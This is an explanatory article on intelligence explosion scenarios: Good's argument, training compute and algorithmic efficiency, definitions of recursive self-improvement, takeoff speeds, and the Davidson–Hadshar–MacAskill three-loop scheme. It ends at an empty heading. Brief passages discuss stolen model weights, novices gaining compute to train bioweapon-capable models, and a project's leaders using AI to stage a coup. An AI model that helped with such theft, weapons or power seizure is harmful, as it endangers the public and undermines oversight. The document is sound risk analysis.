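# Intelligence explosion scenarios and the falling cost of building dangerous AI

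## Self-improving AI and the compute needed to build it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems build better AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. Writers on AI have discussed the possibility since the 1960s, at first by asking what a sufficiently clever machine would do. Much of the present discussion is about how much computing power it takes to build a capable system. That amount falls as researchers find better methods, so a small firm or a criminal group may later be able to build a system with abilities that only the largest companies can afford to build today. An intelligence explosion and the falling need for computing power both involve improvements in the methods for building AI.

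### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, gave the intelligence explosion its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The argument itself takes up only a few lines of the paper:

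1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines, and it can design one better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same in its turn, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good did not explain why the new machine in step 3 should be better than the machine that designed it. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it represents the best that human designers could do. A better designer with the same resources should be able to improve on it.

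Step 4 is weaker, because the gains may shrink with each redesign. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability on some scale, the next adds 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, as the argument requires, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The steps also don't specify how long each redesign takes. If each took ten years, progress would be steady rather than explosive. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the four steps show only that a feedback loop exists. How strong the feedback is and how fast the loop runs are questions of fact, and people who accept all of Good's reasoning still disagree about them and about how strong the feedback must be to count as an explosion.

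Good required more of the machine than his argument needs. A machine that outdid people only at AI research, and was bad at other intellectual tasks, would be enough to start the same cycle of self-improvement. Good also expected an intermediate stage in which people and machines, working very closely together, would produce the best intellectual work.

Good was of two minds about the outcome. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also writes that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations omit. His dates were wrong. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that the first machine would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he had retreated to "more probable than not" before the end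 of the century. These failed guesses are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they are little evidence about what would happen after the machine arrived.

In 1965 Good granted that a machine with merely ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. In his 1962 essay, he had imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of an infant Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". This request combined two goals, getting the same ability for less money and getting more ability, and the difference between them matters a great deal for who ends up with a capable machine.

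### Training a model and running it

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and training accounts for much of the cost of making one.

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output through multiplication and addition. In the main phase of training, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The computer repeats this across trillions of pieces of text. Later phases, which reward the network for things like solving problems correctly, also consist of arithmetic.

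Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large quantities, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026). A FLOP count is an amount of computation. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, because the abbreviations look alike.

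The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of a modern AI chip, would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 300 years, to reach that threshold at full speed. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. A real run would take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Training at this scale therefore requires enormous clusters of chips, which partly explains how much developers spend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although that sum covers much besides training. Developers often don't publish a particular model's training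 compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes as challenging.

Inference means running the model after training, and each use takes far less compute than training does. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a standard network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter.

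Take a model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens:

- Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Writing one token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- Writing an answer of a thousand tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of a second's work for the imaginary chip.

The number of chips needed to run a single copy depends mostly on memory, since the parameters have to sit close to the processor. At one byte each, 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on one or two data-centre chips. A model ten times the size would need perhaps a dozen. Training used ten thousand chips only because it would have taken three centuries on a single chip.

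Because of this gap, anyone who obtains a model's trained weights can skip the large computation needed to train the model. Developers of open-weight models release the weights "for anyone to download and run" (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), and stealing the weights would have the same effect for the thief. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that such a release is irreversible. However, a few chips can run only one copy or a modest number of copies, so someone who wants to serve millions of users or set thousands of agents to work on a problem still needs a great deal of hardware.

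The developer, by contrast, can use its ten thousand chips to run the model once training ends. At full speed they could perform 10¹⁹ operations per second, enough to generate 50 million tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second per copy, that is a million copies. Chips run far below full speed when they generate text, but even at one per cent of full speed they could run ten thousand copies. If the model can do AI research, those copies would outnumber the research staff of most laboratories.

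### Better methods and effective compute

With a fixed training method, a more capable model takes more operations to train, but methods change. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines progress in AI software as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. Examples include the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and the careful filtering of training text. People commonly call all of this algorithmic progress, though Ho suspects that the name is a bit of a misnomer because most of the gains may come from data.

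Suppose a laboratory has 9,000 chips, and that a three-month training run on all of them produces a model of a certain ability. Someone then finds a method that needs a third of the compute for the same result. The laboratory still owns 9,000 chips, but they now do what 27,000 chips would have done under the old method. Its effective compute has tripled. In symbols:

effective compute = efficiency of the methods × training compute

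Efficiency here is relative to a reference year, so the old method counts as 1 and the new one as 3. Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers", an accurate term that Cotra (2026) also uses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Tripling effective compute makes a model as able as one that used the old method and three times the compute. That does not make it three times as able, and how much better it is depends on the task.

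The formula also treats the factor of three as the same for small and huge training runs, whereas Ho presents evidence that some innovations save proportionally more in larger runs. It leaves out the price of chips as well. In Pilz and colleagues' account, hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations yield. Improvements in both cut the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Only better methods reduce the number of operations needed, so cheaper chips don't change the compute requirement in FLOP.

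### One improvement, two uses

The laboratory with the new method can either train on all 9,000 chips and get a model that would previously have taken 27,000, or train the old model again on 3,000 chips and save the other 6,000. Pilz and colleagues call the rise in performance for a fixed budget the *performance effect*, and the fall in the budget needed for a fixed performance the *access effect*. These correspond to the larger machine and the more economical machine in Good's 1962 essay.

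The performance effect contributes to an intelligence explosion because a stronger model is better at AI research. It finds the next improvement sooner, and that improvement goes into a model that is stronger still. The access effect spreads capability, since an organisation that could never have obtained 9,000 chips may well obtain 3,000. Both effects can happen at once because, unlike a chip, a method can be used in several runs at the same time. The leading laboratory can use a method to build a stronger model in the same month that a smaller laboratory uses it to catch up.

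An explosion driven by better methods would therefore also sharply reduce the compute needed to build any model short of the frontier. If AI researchers made training a thousand times more efficient, a model that once took 10,000 chips would take ten, over the same number of months. According to Ho, this could mean that soon after the best models can help novices make biological weapons, the novices have enough compute to train such models themselves.

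That inference depends on the novices knowing the method. A secret method lowers the requirement only for those who know it, and companies guard such methods. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

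Either effect can also occur without the other. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to train a model nearly as good as the parent, but it doesn't advance the frontier, because somebody must train the larger model first. By contrast, a company that doubles its cluster can train a stronger model without lowering the number of operations that anyone else needs. The access effect also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Human researchers have been finding better methods for years, and even if Good's loop turned out to be weak, the compute needed for today's abilities would keep falling as long as they continued this work.

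As of December 2026, AI is already contributing to its own development, and strong models are spreading. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on the index that Raschka (2026) used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. This lag doesn't measure how much compute Moonshot needed to reach that score.

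## What counts as an intelligence explosion

Good set no threshold for an intelligence explosion. Later writers proposed different ones, and several coined new terms. People can therefore agree on everything happening inside an AI laboratory and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

### Vinge's singularity

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought the main rival term, "the Singularity", into wide use. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected it to follow the creation of minds more intelligent than any human's, since such minds would speed up progress and soon create minds more intelligent still. He thought the first of these minds could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers,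 or biological enhancement of the brain.

Part of this definition is awkward to apply because it depends on what people can predict. If forecasters got the arrival of superhuman AI right in every detail, nobody would have to discard any models. The other part, superhuman intelligence, is firmer. Vinge called it the essence of the Singularity and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches". He also doubted that speed was enough. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that ran very fast, and thought strong superhumanity required a better mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

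### Chalmers's argument from AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers observed that people use "singularity" loosely, for technological change too rapid to predict, and very strictly, for speed and intelligence that go to infinity. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) chose a meaning between the two, an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

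Chalmers then turned Good's few lines into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
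3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his explosion could be slow. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are things that stop a system from using its ability to create other systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build the next machine.

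Chalmers supports premise 2 by pointing out that people can usually extend the methods they use to build software. If machine learning produces an AI, a better learning algorithm or more training should produce an AI+. Premise 3 depends on a further assumption, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

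Suppose that human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and can build a machine that scores 110. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one that scores 121, and the scores pass 10,000 after 49 generations. If the percentage gain instead halves with each generation, as in the objection to Good's fourth step, the scores never exceed about 121. Both sequences begin with the same machine, so observers could not tell from the first AI+ which sequence would follow.

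The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the same objection to Chalmers's argument. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a minimum gain for each generation. That answers the formal point, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that every generation can achieve the minimum. His main evidence is that small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design: Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that ability matters a great deal for a given problem, but it is weak evidence about a series of problems that get harder as the designers get better. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) rejects the growth assumptions behind the argument as scientifically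 implausible.

The proportionality thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on a measure of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises along with the first. If the second doesn't rise with the first, AI could become much better at improving AI while its ability to do other science, or to make weapons, hardly changed.

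### Three uses of "recursive self-improvement"

Recent writers talk less about singularities and more about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (June 2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, collected quotations from 28 publications, from Good's paper onwards. He found that most of the terms were never used again after they were coined. Only a handful, including "intelligence explosion" and "singularity", came into common use, and even these have several meanings. For example, the economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, whereas Tom Davidson, who studies AI and growth, set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30%.

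In a note on METR's website, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that everyone takes RSI to involve feedback from the abilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models. People disagree about how much feedback it takes:

- **Any feedback.** RSI occurs whenever AI contributes to better AI. The note attributes this use to Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** The feedback must be strong enough that progress keeps speeding up without additional researchers or computers.
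- **An unaided successor.** An AI system must be able to design and build the next system without people.

In a note accompanying the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and Whitfill decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as a technical term because its competing definitions had caused so much confusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This definition is mathematically clean, but no real event could meet it exactly because physics rules out infinite capability.

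Autonomy and acceleration are separate. An AI might build its successor without help but take ten years to do it, with each successor bringing a smaller gain. A fixed number of people working with steadily improving AI might make faster and faster progress, even if the AI could not do the research alone. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the ability to automate research from actual automation, because a company may keep employing people after AI can match them at the same cost.

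In *Import AI 460*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) distinguishes two kinds of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In "maximalist" RSI, an AI system can autonomously design its own successor, and Clark gives this a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. In "prosaic" RSI, AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. Clark believes that prosaic RSI has started at Anthropic, mainly because the company merges about eight times as much code as it did in 2021–2024, though he doesn't consider this conclusive.

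Without such labels, readers can misunderstand the term. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, a process it called recursive self-improvement. A month later Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and said "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the headlines could easily think that Anthropic had changed its mind. The intermediate definition had not been met in 2026 either, though this is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index increases research productivity by about 9%, while self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%. They add that this gain has been rising.

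An older meaning is narrower than any of these. According to Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing in 2008 about an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Such an AI might notice that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it. Today's models cannot do this because they have no special insight into their own parameters. An AI researcher built on one of them would have to work much as human researchers do, by curating data, tuning settings and training a new model.

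*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls it "hard" RSI when an AI rewrites itself and "easy" RSI when it builds a successor. On this account, an AI that rewrites itself keeps its memories and goals, but a successor trained from scratch may not share those goals, so the AI would have the same worry about its successor that people have about AI. Lermen also thinks self-rewriting would very likely lead to a fast takeoff because the loop has fewer slow steps. But fewer steps only shorten each cycle, and if each rewrite brought half the gain of the last, the AI would just level off sooner.

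### How to sort takeoffs

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists more than a dozen ways of describing it, so people who ask whether it will be "fast" or "slow" may not be using the same scale.

The simplest measure of speed is clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He used clock time because institutions need time to react. Some critics would rather compare that time with the work needed to make AI safe, which is more relevant but much harder to estimate.

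The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. A fast takeoff would be very unusual. AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found that output had doubled so abruptly, relative to earlier doublings, only before 3000 BC. Even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in living memory, since it also leads to an economy that doubles in a year.

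Christiano's test can label steady progress as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* imagines AI that improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until it is nearly able to transform it. Suppose that AI and people do interchangeable work, and that human output stays constant at 100 units a year:

- If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 units to 300. Over the four years before that, AI had grown from about 1 unit to 100, so the total had already gone from about 101 to 200. With a little human growth that makes a doubling, and the takeoff is slow, as a reply under the same post points out.
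- If AI output grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 12.5 units to 125. In the preceding four years the total had risen by only about an eighth, so the takeoff is fast.

AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, with no sudden jump, so continuity is a further axis. A takeoff is continuous if AI develops roughly as people would expect from past trends. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happen at once. The result depends on which past trend one extends. For example, a forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's growth would have predicted the next century's growth badly.

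The last axis is whether one project pulls ahead of the rest of the world or many advance together, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats these axes as separate questions and classifies well-known views on each. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion with a sudden jump and a single leading project. Christiano expects an explosion with no sudden jump and many capable projects. Hanson expects no intelligence explosion, but he still thinks the economy could come to double every few weeks or months.

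### Four test cases

Four imaginary developments show how far the definitions diverge.

| Definition | Pace doubles with AI help, then levels off | AI writes most code, pace unchanged | Robots double the factories each year, AI no smarter | AI gets cheaper to copy, no cleverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid rise to superhuman intelligence | No | No | No | No |
| RSI as any feedback | Yes | Yes | No | If AI finds the savings |
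| Self-sustaining acceleration in AI capability | During the rise, if staff and chips stay fixed | No | No | No |
| RSI as an unaided successor | No | No | No | If AI builds the cheaper version alone |
| Economic growth above 30% a year | No | No | Yes | Possibly |

A laboratory might make its methods three times as efficient each year. If AI help doubles that pace, the yearly gain becomes ninefold, and after three years the methods are 729 times as efficient instead of 27, even though the pace stopped rising early on. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and expect AI to cause them, because it will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. If AI can improve only the part that uses half of the compute, even eliminating that part saves no more than half. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would require more than a spurt. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*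 (2026), he considers RSI to have clearly begun when people can expect the acceleration to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. But a spurt and the start of an explosion look alike while the pace is still rising.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and human review of that code had become a new bottleneck. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the pace, and if the project is really waiting for experiments to finish, the pace may not change at all. The laboratory would then not have prosaic RSI in Clark's sense, though it would still meet the looser definition. The AI may still be useful in that case, because progress might have slowed without it if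 new ideas are getting harder to find.

The robots would transform the world without an intelligence explosion. Once their factories made up most of the economy, output would double every year, far above the thresholds of Nordhaus and Davidson. Vinge would presumably have classed this as technical riches. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, whom Cunningham quotes, make the relevant distinction between machines that can "self-replicate" and machines that can "self-improve". The factories would also multiply at a constant rate, so their growth, however fast, would not accelerate.

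Cheaper copies of AI systems are the hardest case to classify. Chalmers counts neither extra speed nor extra copies as greater intelligence, but a million copies of a competent researcher can do more than one. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* therefore allows for an intelligence explosion in which AI systems design better hardware and the hardware runs more AI systems, even if no individual system becomes cleverer. Cunningham and colleagues note that the efficiency of algorithms could also accelerate while capabilities did not, for example if models had reached a hard ceiling. This would not be an intelligence explosion by most definitions, but the compute needed to build a model at that ceiling would fall faster and faster.

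## Explosions sorted by what AI improves: software, chip design or chip factories

AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or building more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats each of these as a separate feedback loop and sorts explosions by the loops they need. The paper sets no threshold for how fast progress must be, so people who define an explosion differently can still use its scheme. Which loop is involved also affects who can afford a capable model, since only the software loop reduces the number of operations needed to train one.

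### The three loops

Software here means everything that improves AI without better or more chips: training algorithms, data, fine-tuning after the main training phase, and ways of using extra computation while a model works on an answer. In the software loop, AI takes over the work of the research and engineering staff at the leading AI companies. One pass goes like this:

1. AI systems look for a better method and test it in experiments.
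2. The company trains a new model with the method.
3. The new model is a better researcher, or cheaper to run, so the same chips supply more research labour.
4. That labour goes into finding the next method.

Training a leading model takes about three months and is the main delay in the software loop. Fine-tuning and other improvements to a finished model take much less time, so a company can make several between training runs. Chip design has long had a similar feedback loop, in which better chips power better tools for designing chips. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the software loop may differ in how much of the work AI does. As AI replaces people on more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the next one. The same paper warns that a shortage of data, or of compute for experiments, may slow the loop.

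In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The number of factories stays the same, but each chip does more. Even if software doesn't improve, a developer can use the better chips to train a larger model or run more copies of the old one. Both provide more labour for the next round of chip research.

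Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but the first few chips add little to the total. Based on the growth of NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many chips as already exist takes about twelve months. A developer could move sooner by putting a larger share of the new chips into its biggest training runs.

In the chip production loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the chip factories. The extra chips train and run better AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. A new chip factory takes years to build, so this loop is the slowest. All these delays reflect present technology, and AI might shorten them.

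The authors call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists six examples, four of which would count as software and two as chip technology. One could also separate fine-tuning from training, or chip design from the basic materials science behind it.

Grouping components into loops affects the speed estimates, because a slow component might hold up the rest of its loop. Davidson and colleagues reply that the slow components mostly contribute little, and that AI will automate the fast ones first and then use the gains to speed up the others. That answer is reasonable for materials science but works less well for ASML. They count ASML's research among the larger drivers of progress, but its new machines have to be built and installed in factories before they can print chips. The estimate of "many months" may therefore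 be optimistic for an important part of the chip technology loop.

### How the loops stack

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first because the work is entirely virtual, AI companies can record their own staff doing it, and quick results give them a strong reason to start there. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice at other companies, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

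The software loop would keep running after the chip loops started, so the authors combine the loops cumulatively:

| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Slowest step | Odds that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a model (months) | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Producing new chips (many months) | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
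| Full-stack | All of the above, plus the labour of making chips | Building factories (years) | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the room is in effective compute.

On this scheme, an intelligence explosion could still happen if the software loop is weak, but it would take longer to get going. If software gains ran out after a year, better chips could restart them, because a new chip design allows software improvements specific to it and more compute allows more experiments.

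### What the odds rest on

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines progress as accelerating if each advance of a given size, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. This happens when the returns to research, meaning the number of times a loop's output doubles when its cumulative research input doubles, are above one. The paper puts the returns for software at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so it gives a software explosion roughly even odds.

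Their figure for chip technology comes from a chain of adjustments:

- Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research brought about five doublings in the computation that a dollar buys.
- Thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of those inputs, which cuts the figure to three.
- Better hardware allows more capable models as well as more copies, and the authors double the figure to six for this.
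- The easiest improvements are gone, which brings it down to about four.
- Some experts believe that current chip technology is approaching its limits, so the authors lower it again by an unstated amount.

Doubling the figure to account for more capable models is generous. Without the doubling, the same discount for lost easy improvements would leave returns of about two, still above one. But the authors give only a 65% chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself, so they evidently don't put much trust in this series of estimates.

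The case for chip production is simpler. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, which gives returns of one, and better robot designs raise returns further. Scarce raw materials could reduce returns below one, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The authors put the odds for this loop alone at about 80%.

The returns from separate feedback loops can be added together. Suppose that doubling research input brings 0.7 doublings in software efficiency and 0.6 doublings in chip performance. Neither loop would accelerate alone, because both figures are below one. But effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles 1.3 times, and progress accelerates.

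If the three loops were independent, the chance that software or chip technology had returns above one would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83%, and including chip production would raise it to about 97%. The paper's estimates are lower, at 75% and 90%, because the loops are likely to succeed or fail together. All three would be weaker if extra intelligence didn't help research much, for example because researchers mostly wait for other things.

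*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds the combination into a formal growth model. Research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. In a simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Real growth would hit some limit first, but the result suggests the loops could reinforce one another long before robots run whole chip factories.

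These odds apply once AI has fully automated the relevant work, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so they aren't forecasts that an explosion will happen. Leaving out those obstacles matters most for the full-stack explosion, which has the best odds, because mines, factories and power stations, unlike software updates, need land and permits.

### How much room there is

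Any feedback loop must stop accelerating as it nears physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far away those limits are.

**Software.** A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought, where Davidson and MacAskill work, compares this with a hypothetical model that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more. AI training could become even more efficient than human learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search limited by biological constraints. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for such reasons, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

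**Chip technology.** Landauer's limit, the physical minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At ten erasures per operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so their energy efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million. The current chip paradigm allows only about a hundredfold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go beyond the limit.

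**Chip production.** AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Their share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the power available to AI chips by about 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

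Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Forethought rounds the two chip figures down and gets 12 for a software explosion, 12 + 6 = 18 for an AI-technology explosion, and 18 + 5 = 23 for a full-stack explosion, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. In recent years, three orders of magnitude have produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software alone could bring four more such advances. This much room for improvement could also allow very fast progress. Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute would eventually double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace.

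The three figures are not equally reliable. Physicists know how much energy the Sun gives off, but nobody knows how much better a machine could learn than a brain. An improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would cut the 10²⁹ FLOP training run to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single chip at 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in under two minutes. That improvement is safer to read as a guess at what physics permits than as a prediction. But even six orders of magnitude would cut the run to 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand such chips at full speed would finish in a little over a day. A software explosion could therefore stop far short of any physical limit and still let a great many organisations train a human-level model, if they knew the methods.

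### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible.

In the **gradual** scenario, improving both software and chip technology is not enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020–2024, because factories take time to build, and speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

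The **bumpy** scenario starts with a rapid software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude. AI-technology or full-stack explosions follow later and start slowly.

In the **rapid** scenario, the software explosion covers six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI can cut the delays in chip research and factory building, so the explosions in chip design and chip factories are under way before progress noticeably slows.

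Even the rapid scenario is slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which Davidson and colleagues consider very unlikely because compute is limited and training a new model takes months.

The bumpy and rapid scenarios begin with the same burst of software progress, but capability could spread to other developers more easily in the bumpy one. In that scenario, the leading developer has made training about a thousand times more efficient and must then wait for new chips before it can get much further ahead. Other developers could use that time to discover or steal its methods, a chance they might never get in the rapid scenario.

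### Who would hold power

A software explosion runs on chips that already exist, so power would go to whoever owns the most chips and has the best algorithms. Most AI chips and most leading developers are in the United States. Davidson and colleagues think a large enough explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. They add that the leaders of the project behind it might use their AI to stage a coup.

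In an AI-technology explosion, the same owners would control the AI, but they would depend on the companies that make chips and chip-making equipment. This would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands some indirect power. A full-stack explosion would also require mines, construction and a lot of energy, so it would probably involve many more countries. China and the Gulf states would have an advantage because they can expand industry quickly. The authors suspect that authoritarian governments would generally do well, since they can approve construction faster and keep savings rates higher. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Forethought) discusses whether such governments could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race to expand industry.

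Even if power were spread over many countries, very few people could hold it within each one. The classification also identifies who owns the necessary inputs today, but that could change if a government saw an explosion coming and seized the chips on its territory.

### Broad automation and the industrial explosion

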